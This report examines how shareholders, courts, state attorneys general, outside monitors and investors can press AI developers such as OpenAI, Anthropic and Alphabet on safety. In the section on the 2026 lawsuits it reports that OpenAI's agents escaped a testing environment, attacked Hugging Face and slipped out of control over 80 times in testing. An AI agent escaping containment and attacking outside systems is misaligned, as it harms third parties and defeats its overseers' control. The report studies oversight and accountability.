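Alphabet opposed the audit committee proposal, citing its board's technical expertise and a new Risk and Compliance Committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats that committee as the only sign that a proposal had influenced the company. The evidence for this is weak, because the board created the committee in October 2025, months before the vote, and it met only once that year. A shareholder also says that Alphabet ended its board committees' formal oversight of human rights in the same month, so the change may have been a reorganization rather than a concession.

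Microsoft made a more substantial change in September 2025, when it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Nine months earlier, shareholders had rejected a proposal on the company's data operations in places with poor human rights records. Microsoft credited reporting by the *Guardian* that the Israeli military was using the company's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. GeekWire also describes a summer of criticism and protests over the military's use of Microsoft technology. The shareholders who voted for the proposal may have added to the pressure, but they don't appear to have been the main cause.

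Wealthier investors have since joined the shareholders behind the human rights proposal. The filers for the December 2026 meeting own more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. That is still only about 0.01% of the company, so the result will depend on the big fund managers.

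## Lawsuits, settlements and the monitors they install

Founders with most of the votes can defeat a shareholder proposal, but they can't vote down a lawsuit. Most of the seven developers are Delaware companies, and Delaware law gives small shareholders three rights that could bear on safety. They can inspect a company's records, sue its directors on the company's behalf and, at a public benefit corporation, sue to enforce the duty to balance profit against other interests. (Microsoft is a Washington company and SpaceX a Texas one. Texas lets a listed company require up to 3% of the shares before anyone sues on its behalf, which at SpaceX would stop nearly everybody.)

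### Inspecting the records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any shareholder, however small, inspect company records for a purpose connected with owning the shares, such as investigating wrongdoing. The shareholder must first show a *credible basis* for suspecting wrongdoing, for example from news reports or a regulator's findings. This requires much less than proving that wrongdoing probably happened, but disagreement with a company's strategy isn't enough. A shareholder who wrote to Alphabet saying only that advanced AI is dangerous would not get access to any records.

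In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the company records that shareholders can obtain. A successful request now yields mainly formal documents, such as board minutes, the papers directors received for their decisions, and three years of financial statements. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. They can rarely get emails, because a company with proper minutes has to produce additional records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential.

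Requests to inspect company records fail when the suspicion is too vague or the shareholder asks for too much. A successful inspection doesn't directly change anything at the company, and shareholders mainly use it to gather evidence for another lawsuit. In 2019 a Delaware court ordered Facebook to open records on its handling of user data, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users. Shareholders went on to sue Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors. They settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial.

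### Suing directors who ignore a central risk

In a *derivative suit*, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors, and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholder must have owned shares when the alleged wrong took place, so people who bought Anthropic stock in November 2026 can't sue over earlier conduct. The board normally decides whether the company sues anyone. A court will let a shareholder go ahead without the board only if at least half of the directors couldn't judge the matter impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves.

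Suits over neglected risks take their name from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid doctors for referrals. Shareholders must prove either that the directors never really tried to set up a system for reporting a central risk to the board, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough, and most company charters protect directors from paying damages for it. The judge in *Caremark* thought this might be the hardest claim in corporate law to win.

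Courts have let a few shareholder suits against directors over safety go ahead. In 2015, listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell killed three people. The board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors to proceed. In 2021 a judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and the company agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

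Both claims relied on the boards having no proper system for hearing about safety. That would be hard to argue at OpenAI or Anthropic, where the company's board or parent has a safety committee and the company publishes a safety policy. A shareholder would more likely have to show that directors heard warnings and deliberately did nothing. The best evidence of that is often in emails, so the 2025 changes to inspection rights probably hurt this kind of claim most.

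A second obstacle is that Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors responsible for letting a company break the law than for letting it take a lawful risk that turns out badly. After hackers used SolarWinds' software to break into American government agencies, shareholders sued the company's directors for neglecting cybersecurity. A judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the shareholders hadn't alleged that the directors let the company break the law.

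A developer that lawfully releases a dangerous model is in a similar position to SolarWinds. New safety laws may change this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so directors who knowingly let their company ignore its framework would be easier to sue. Unauthorised access to another company's computers is also illegal in most places, even when an AI agent does it.

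### Suing over the public benefit

Under Section 367 of the same law, shareholders can sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of its shares, alone or together. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At $78 a share, the top of Anthropic's offering range, shareholders would need about 25,600 shares, which even a small pension fund could afford. OpenAI isn't listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%, which was worth about $10 billion at the valuation of roughly $500 billion in its 2025 restructuring.

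Shareholders who own enough shares can sue, but directors meet the balancing duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. A board that was told a safeguard would delay a profitable model, discussed it for an hour and released the model anyway would probably be protected. Few shareholders have brought such a suit, and there seems to be no reported case of a court ordering directors to give a public benefit more weight.

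### The Alphabet settlement

The most useful recent example from an AI developer concerned antitrust, not AI safety. In 2021, shareholders led by public pension funds in Detroit and Bucks County, Pennsylvania, filed a derivative suit against Alphabet's leaders, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. They claimed that the defendants had exposed the company to antitrust liability over its search engine, advertising technology and app store. By the time the case settled, federal judges had found that Google broke the law in both search and advertising technology, so the shareholders could point to legal violations, which the SolarWinds plaintiffs could not.

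Under the settlement filed in May 2025, Alphabet agreed to spend at least $500 million over ten years on compliance. It also agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance, a committee of senior vice presidents to report to Pichai on regulatory issues, and a committee of product managers and compliance staff. Alphabet must keep the reforms for at least four years. The company denied wrongdoing. Shareholders received no cash, but their lawyers could ask for up to $80 million in fees. Such fees help explain why people bring these suits even though the proceeds go to the company.

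An average of $50 million a year is modest for Alphabet, about 0.05% of its 2024 profit, and the company might have spent some of it anyway. The board committee may matter more, because it makes particular directors responsible for compliance and leaves a record of what they heard. Shareholders would also find it harder to win a later *Caremark* claim by arguing that the board had no compliance system at all.

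The settlement probably led to the Risk and Compliance Committee that Alphabet cited in 2026 when it opposed a proposal on AI oversight. The shareholder behind that proposal also cited the settlement, in a statement in PRI's database, as an illustration of what "unaddressed vulnerabilities in AI governance systems" can lead to. This stretches the facts, since the suit was about competition. But the settlement does show that two pension funds with a strong legal claim could get a new board committee at a company where the founders can defeat any proposal for one.

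### What OpenAI promised two states

State attorneys general can sue a company without owning shares in it. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed it to keep the nonprofit in charge, and in October 2025 each agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a set of commitments. They had bargaining power largely because an objection could have delayed the whole restructuring in court.

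OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025) contains the most detailed public version of the terms. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the balancing duty of Anthropic's directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, can require safeguards and veto releases, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety.

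Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, attends the company's board and committee meetings as an observer and receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus any further safety information they get. Unlike an ordinary board observer, he can report what he hears to a committee that can stop a release. The committee therefore has control over that one decision, provided its members are willing to use it.

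OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such a change. Senior company executives must be available to meet state officials every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI promised Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes.

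The 21-day rule doesn't cover the release of a dangerous model or an accident during testing. California can raise those subjects at the quarterly meetings, but the memorandum doesn't provide the state with money for experts to examine a model. The terms protect the structure that is supposed to produce safe decisions, but OpenAI still makes those decisions.

Critics disagreed about how much the states had won. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, which the coalition had fought, but also found weaknesses. The September 2024 document that apparently sets out the safety committee's exact powers is unpublished. Two-thirds of the shareholders can dismiss the company's directors, though no more than a third of the board in a year. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the share price rises at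 least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour speed. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business.

### The terms under pressure in 2026

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had meanwhile sued it in federal court for abandoning its charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, former directors testified that Sam Altman had misled them, but the jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, as Gioino reports. The verdict left the October 2025 terms in place and left the attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to enforce OpenAI's mission.

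In early May a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit his agreement because of new evidence from the trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The request had some basis in the agreement's text, since California had agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material. Bonta doesn't appear to have reopened the agreement.

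A harder test came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and said his office had been engaged with the incident from the start (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He then served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had served its own subpoena.

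On 16 November California sued OpenAI and its nonprofit Foundation, accusing them of misleading the public about the safety of their testing and of creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these cases were attacks on other organisations. California wants the court to order safe testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

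The suit shows that the 2025 memorandum settled little. The suit's two claims rest on general California law on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which the state could have used without any agreement. States without such an agreement also acted. Pennsylvania joined a coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Eight states sued the company in October over harm to ChatGPT users.

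The promised meetings don't seem to have given California the information it wanted either. In its complaint, the state describes OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", company blog posts and redacted messages (quoted via CyberScoop in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published a detailed technical report along with an independent one.

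There seems to be no public record of the safety committee using its power to halt a release, though it may have demanded changes in private. But that power comes too late for a case like Hugging Face, where the agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The committee's authority to review the development process is more relevant, but outsiders can't tell how it used that authority before July.

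### Facebook's two privacy assessors

If California wins a court order, somebody will have to check that OpenAI obeys it. A *monitor* is a person or firm appointed under a settlement or order to do this. Alphabet's compliance committees and OpenAI's safety committee don't quite fit this definition, because they belong to the organisations they oversee. Facebook has had outside assessors for more than a decade, under two orders with different rules.

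The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Facebook in 2011 of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. The final order in 2012 required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, but the FTC had to approve the choice. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report, but later ones only if the FTC asked.

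In its report for the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that a researcher had passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, but the redacted report that the FTC later released doesn't mention this. PwC had mostly tested whether Facebook followed the controls that its managers described, and an assessor can do that competently without finding out that an outside app has taken millions of people's data.

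The 2012 order did make the breach expensive. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties from one that violates an order. In 2019 it alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. Even so, Facebook's shares rose on the day news of the sum came out. Investors had expected a fine of that size and may have been relieved that the settlement didn't change the company's business model.

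The 2019 order also changed the assessor's job by requiring the new assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying mainly on what managers say. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove the assessor. The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors.

The new assessor found much more. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had identified gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. The FTC proposed to stop Meta, formerly Facebook, from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied fully. Meta challenged the FTC in court. One comparison can't prove that the new rules made the difference, because the later assessor also started after a scandal and had a much larger programme to examine. But an assessor who runs tests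 is more likely to find problems that managers haven't mentioned.

### What makes a monitor effective

| | Facebook, 2012 order | Facebook, 2019 order | OpenAI, 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | PwC | A new outside assessor | The nonprofit's safety committee; state officials in meetings |
| Scope | Privacy controls, largely as managers described them | The privacy programme, with the assessor's own tests | Committee: model development and release. States: mainly changes to the corporate structure |
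| Who pays | Facebook | Facebook | OpenAI, including state experts for structural changes |
| Who receives the findings | Facebook; the FTC on request after the first report | The FTC and a committee of independent directors | The nonprofit's board, which largely overlaps with the company's |
| After a breach | Penalties in court | Penalties in court | A state can sue; no penalty fixed in advance |

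The scope of a monitor's review probably matters most. PwC could do everything the 2012 order required and still miss the biggest privacy failure in Facebook's history. Similarly, a monitor who checked only whether an AI developer had followed its release procedure could miss agents escaping during a test. To catch that, the monitor would need access to the testing systems and the records of what the agents did, including in tests the developer hadn't chosen to report.

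Facebook paid both assessors, so payment can't explain the difference between them. Experiments on auditors suggest that it matters who pays them. Companies nearly always pay for their monitors, but giving someone else the power to choose and dismiss a monitor can offset some of the pressure to please the company. After Apple lost a case over fixing the prices of e-books, a judge appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich as its monitor in 2013. Apple objected to his fees of $1,100 an hour and tried to have him removed, but it had to keep him because the decision belonged to the court.

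A monitor's findings also have to reach someone who is able and willing to act on them. If a monitor at OpenAI reported only to the nonprofit's board, most of the readers would also be directors of the company being monitored. If the states received the reports too, they could act without first fighting over a subpoena. They would need to act faster than the FTC, which proposed its new restrictions on Meta nearly two years after the assessor's first report. A delay that long would be far too late for most AI models.

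Finally, a breach has to cost more than compliance. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both the company and the Foundation, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations another way, perhaps by the number of people misled. Having to give up profits could also cost OpenAI a lot, but the state would first have to show which profits came from unsafe testing. An order barring OpenAI from further tests of its most capable agents until a monitor confirmed the safeguards would avoid that calculation, and delay would then hurt the company instead of the state.

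## Investors who supply or withhold money and computing power

An investor or supplier can often put pressure on an AI developer without anyone's permission, by withholding something the developer needs. California, by contrast, has to persuade a judge before it can change how OpenAI tests its agents. Refusing to buy new shares keeps cash out of the company, but selling existing shares doesn't, because they only pass to another owner. Investors can also put money in, hoping that the managers who spend it will listen to them.

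### Selling existing shares

When a pension fund sells Alphabet shares, the buyer pays the fund and Alphabet's cash doesn't change. The sale could matter if the buyer pushed the company harder than the fund did. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) considers this unlikely, since people who sell over a social concern presumably care about it more than the people who buy. The sale could also lower the share price. That would raise the company's *cost of capital*, the return it must offer investors, and some projects would no longer be worth funding.

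Berk and van Binsbergen estimate this effect for American shares. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of the market, and the companies they avoid make up about a quarter of it. The avoided companies' returns move closely with those of the rest, so other investors need little extra return to swap one group for the other. Divestment therefore raises the avoided companies' cost of capital by only 0.0044 percentage points, which would add $440,000 a year to the cost of financing a $10 billion data centre.

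A textbook model, in which investors weigh return against risk, shows why the number is so small. Suppose investors with a fraction s of all the money refuse to hold companies that make up a fraction d of the market. Everyone else must hold more of those companies, and wants an extra annual return of roughly

m × d × (1 − ρ²) × s / (1 − s)

Here m is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, and ρ is the correlation between the avoided companies and the others. With s at 2%, d at 25%, and assumed values of 6% for m and 0.925 for ρ, the formula also gives 0.44 basis points. If s rises to 80%, the formula gives an extra return of almost 0.9 percentage points, enough to stop some projects. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise conclude that sellers would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

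A divestment campaign against AI developers alone would probably do little better. If the developers made up a fifth of the market and the correlation (ρ) between their returns and the rest of the market's were only 0.8, sales by 2% of investors would raise the developers' cost of capital by about 0.9 basis points.

Share prices fit this prediction. Berk and van Binsbergen found that joining or leaving the index behind Vanguard's social index fund, the largest of its kind, had little effect on a company's share price. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites a 1999 study that found that divestment during the campaign against apartheid had no effect on the share prices of South African companies.

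### Why a vote can do more than a sale

Broccardo and colleagues compare selling shares with voting in a mathematical model. Each company can pay a cost δ to become clean, which prevents harm h to people outside it. There are many investors, each of whom owns a small stake in every company and knows δ and h. As in Hart and Zingales' earlier model, each investor treats a dollar of harm to someone else as a loss of λ dollars to herself. But she counts a decision's whole effect on other people, whereas in the earlier model she counted only a fraction proportional to her stake.

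If a company has r equal shareholders, each bears δ/r of the cost of cleaning up and the other owners bear the rest. A shareholder votes for the clean option if

λ × [h − (1 − 1/r) × δ] > δ / r

As r grows, her own cost approaches zero, so she votes for the clean option whenever h is greater than δ, provided λ is above zero. A majority who care even slightly about others therefore choose what is best for society.

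Their example is the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million on incinerating a toxic chemical instead of polluting the Ohio River. The pollution did an estimated $350 million of harm. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost 19 cents by voting to incinerate. The Bronfman family, which owned about 20% of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million. (Broccardo and colleagues stress that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision.)

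Investors must care much more about strangers before they will sell their shares. If a fraction of investors sell their shares in dirty companies, the share price falls by only that fraction of the cleaning cost, because less scrupulous investors buy the cheaper shares. When a third of investors sell, for example, the price falls by a third of the cleaning cost, so only some managers find it worthwhile to clean up. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would sell unless some investors valued a stranger's dollar at 4 cents or more. Even then, some companies would stay dirty unless every investor cared that much.

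In the model, selling shares works better than voting only when most shareholders are completely selfish. A vote then achieves nothing, but a minority who sell may still change a few companies. Selling can also backfire by making companies clean up when doing so costs more than the harm.

For AI developers, the model's most important assumption is that a majority vote binds the company. Broccardo and colleagues note that founders who expect pressure from shareholders may set up two classes of stock to resist it. At a founder-controlled developer, people with large holdings decide the vote. In the earlier example of $50 billion of safety work, the owners lose $42.5 billion on balance and spare other people $92.5 billion of expected harm. An investor with a hundred-millionth of the company would lose $425 and should vote for the work if she cares about strangers at all. A founder with a tenth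 of the shares would lose $4.25 billion, and would have to value a stranger's dollar at about 8 cents to vote for it.

The model also leaves out publicity, which Broccardo and colleagues call its biggest limitation. A divestment campaign can make the news every time a famous institution joins, while a shareholder vote does so only once or twice. A university that sells its Alphabet shares may get students, journalists and politicians to pay attention, even though the sale won't affect Google's budget. Sellers also have to keep their promise not to own the shares, even if those shares turn out to be more profitable than their other investments.

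### Refusing new money

Refusing new money should matter more, because the company then has to find it elsewhere. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing changes much when a project is profitable, since plenty of other investors will fund it. Their argument is strong for a large listed company but weaker for a private one that needs billions of dollars within months, because few investors can supply that much.

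Suppose a developer worth $100 billion wants to raise another $10 billion. The new investors would get 10/110 of the company, or 9.1%. If the developer's preferred investor refuses and the next one values the company at only $90 billion, raising the same amount takes a 10% stake. The existing owners give up an extra 0.9% of a company worth $110 billion after the investment, or about $1 billion. They should accept a safety condition from the preferred investor if it costs them less than that. If other investors would pay the full price without the condition, the developer can reject it and lose nothing.

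OpenAI's investors have used this kind of leverage, though not for safety. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. The Japanese group SoftBank led a $40 billion round in 2025 and could reportedly cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but the attorneys general had pressed it to keep the nonprofit in charge, so the investors got only part of what they wanted.

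Anthropic has had much less need of any particular investor since its listing on 19 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company itself was due to receive about $79.4 billion of that, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Added to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted before the listing, this gives Anthropic about $210 billion, enough for three years of computing and related commitments at the rate due in the year to September 2027. But those commitments total more than four times that sum, so Anthropic may need investors again if its revenue disappoints.

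Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that the money strengthened Anthropic's resolve and that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He has a point, since a developer with $210 billion can afford to ignore investors who want a faster release, but it can also ignore those who want a slower one. Since the listing, some of the pressure comes from the share price instead of investors' funding decisions, because Anthropic's employees own shares and will notice if a delay lowers the shares' value.

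### Investors with a safety purpose

Some investors have funded AI developers because they were worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested early in DeepMind, a London AI company founded in 2010. He has said he wanted to voice concern from the inside and to take the place of investors who didn't care about the danger.

Any influence DeepMind's early investors had was hard to preserve after Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly got Google to promise an ethics board as part of the sale, but the board is said to have met only once. The founders then spent years asking for more legal independence, and Google ended those talks in 2021.

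That same year Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He later told the news site Semafor that he had mixed feelings at the time, because he welcomed a company focused on safety but thought another developer also meant proliferation. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which suggests that he didn't think investing was enough.

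Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gained more definite influence with its money. In 2017 it committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. The two organisations already had personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

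Karnofsky left the board in 2021. While he was on it, OpenAI published a charter promising that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. OpenAI also set up its for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Karnofsky had a vote on such matters, but no public evidence shows what OpenAI would have done without him. Open Philanthropy explained its hopes for the grant in far more detail than the grant's results.

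In 2024 the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought shares in Anthropic. ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech* describes the combined investment as limited in size and without specific governance or voting rights. The article expresses hope that the foundations can still educate or inspire Anthropic on subjects such as human rights and the future of work. It quotes Susan Mac Cormac, a corporate governance lawyer, as saying that the key is provisions that give socially minded investors a voice at board level. The foundations had no such provisions, and they don't appear to have announced any change in Anthropic's conduct resulting from their investment.

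Critics object that money meant to make AI development safer speeds it up. The objection is strongest for Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was nearly a quarter of the about $130 million OpenAI says it raised in donations as a nonprofit. Tallinn's round helped to start a company that now competes with the leading AI developers. His defenders can plausibly reply, though nobody can check, that the former OpenAI researchers would have found other backers, perhaps ones less willing to accept a trust with power over the board.

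The foundations are less open to this criticism. They reportedly bought at least some of their shares from the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, so that money went to FTX's creditors and didn't help Anthropic buy chips. But it also gave Anthropic no reason to offer concessions. An investor's money buys influence mainly when the company needs it, which is also when it does most to help the company grow. Someone who invests for safety therefore needs a specific return, such as a board seat or a binding promise, that justifies the faster growth.

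### Partners who rent out computers

Cloud companies provide developers with computing power and customers as well as money. After Anthropic's IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic must spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. Together, these commitments average about $27 billion a year.

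Contracts like these also limit the suppliers, since Amazon presumably can't cut Anthropic off over an ordinary disagreement. A supplier has more bargaining power when Anthropic wants additional chips, earlier delivery or a new contract. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies may put their own needs ahead of Anthropic's, or favor other customers, including Anthropic competitors they have invested in.

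In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had offered to buy at over $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon got more than twice as many shares as the same money would have bought at the higher price. Part of the discount may reflect earlier agreements between the companies or the value of the computing power included in the deal. Either way, the concession was about price, and it shows how much a developer will give up to keep a supplier happy.

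*Staged funding* lets a partner bargain again before each payment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in April, with $10 billion at once and the rest dependent on milestones. Amazon offered up to $20 billion on top of its $5 billion. A revenue milestone would encourage Anthropic to release models sooner, while one based on an outside test of its security would encourage it to protect them better.

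The cloud companies' marketplaces may offer the most practical way to influence safety. Sales through them grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026, Lichtenberg reports. A cloud company would not need a vote or a board seat to require every developer in its marketplace to pass an independent test, and refusing could be expensive for the developer. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft take a fee on these sales and offer their own models too, so they would be giving up income and setting rules for their competitors. There seems to be no public record of any of them requiring a new safeguard against catastrophic harm as a condition of selling Claude.

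Some partners also have *consent rights*, which let them block particular decisions. OpenAI couldn't complete its 2025 restructuring without Microsoft's agreement. The resulting deal gave Microsoft a 27% stake, rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a promise from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. This joint veto might have made releases safer, but in 2022 Microsoft rushed ahead and tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it to *The New York Times* in 2024.

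### November 2023

The OpenAI board had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and it did so on 17 November 2023. No investor could appoint a director, and the company had told investors in its legal documents to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Four of the six directors voted to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy. They said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

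Employees had financial as well as personal reasons to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and more than 700 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow them.

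Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable. Researchers who leave a developer usually lose access to its computers and models, but Microsoft owned the computers and had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Semafor reported that weekend that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of it as computing credit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described the company's position in an interview as "below them, above them, around them". *Exit versus Voice*, by Broccardo and colleagues, predicts that refusals to work will succeed more often than consumer boycotts where skilled workers are hard to replace, as OpenAI's researchers were.

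The directors agreed late on 21 November to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman accepted an investigation into the affair and didn't rejoin the board until March 2024.

Many people concerned about safety regard Altman's reinstatement as a disaster. OpenAI had created its board to put the mission ahead of investors, but the first time the directors used their greatest power, firing the chief executive, people with money at stake reversed the decision within five days. Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She and McCauley, another of those directors, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand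 the pressure of profit. The same month, Jan Leike, who led the team working on control of highly capable AI, resigned, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI then broke up the team.

Altman's defenders say the dispute wasn't about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and, according to OpenAI's summary, blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as a cause. The old directors never gave employees a convincing explanation. If they had held out, most of the researchers might have gone to Microsoft, where no nonprofit could have supervised them. On this view, the employees saved the nonprofit supervision that the attorneys general could later protect.

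Both sides have an interest in their version, and OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full report. The affair is stronger evidence about power than about safety. The board had legal control of the company, but most of what made it valuable could move to Microsoft within weeks. In November 2023 employees threatened to leave to get their chief executive back. They could have used the same threat to demand a safer release, as Google's employees did over a military contract in 2018. A future board that wants to dismiss a popular chief executive over safety will need to explain itself to the staff and find out beforehand what its main supplier would do.

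### Microsoft's observer seat and the competition authorities

Microsoft asked for better notice of such events, and by the end of November the new board had agreed to give it an observer seat. An observer can warn directors about a danger and learn of one early. The seat was potentially more useful to Microsoft than to most observers because Microsoft could use what it learned in its next negotiation over money or computing power. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made significant progress and that Microsoft was confident in the company's direction. Competition authorities were examining the partnership at the time, and many industry commentators thought this was the real reason.

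Those authorities had to decide how much influence amounts to a merger. British law lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) review a deal that gives one company *material influence* over another's policy, which is less than control. In September 2024, the CMA found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell below the legal size thresholds for review. It decided that November that Google didn't have even material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had never gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. The European Commission had also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

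In January 2025 the FTC (2025) published a staff report on partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers. The staff described terms that gave the cloud companies rights to consultation and some rights of control and exclusivity, and that committed developers to spending much of the investment on their partner's cloud. They worried that such terms could give the cloud companies sensitive information about their competitors and make it harder for developers to switch suppliers. The report did not require any company to change its terms. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it began the inquiry, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had feared.

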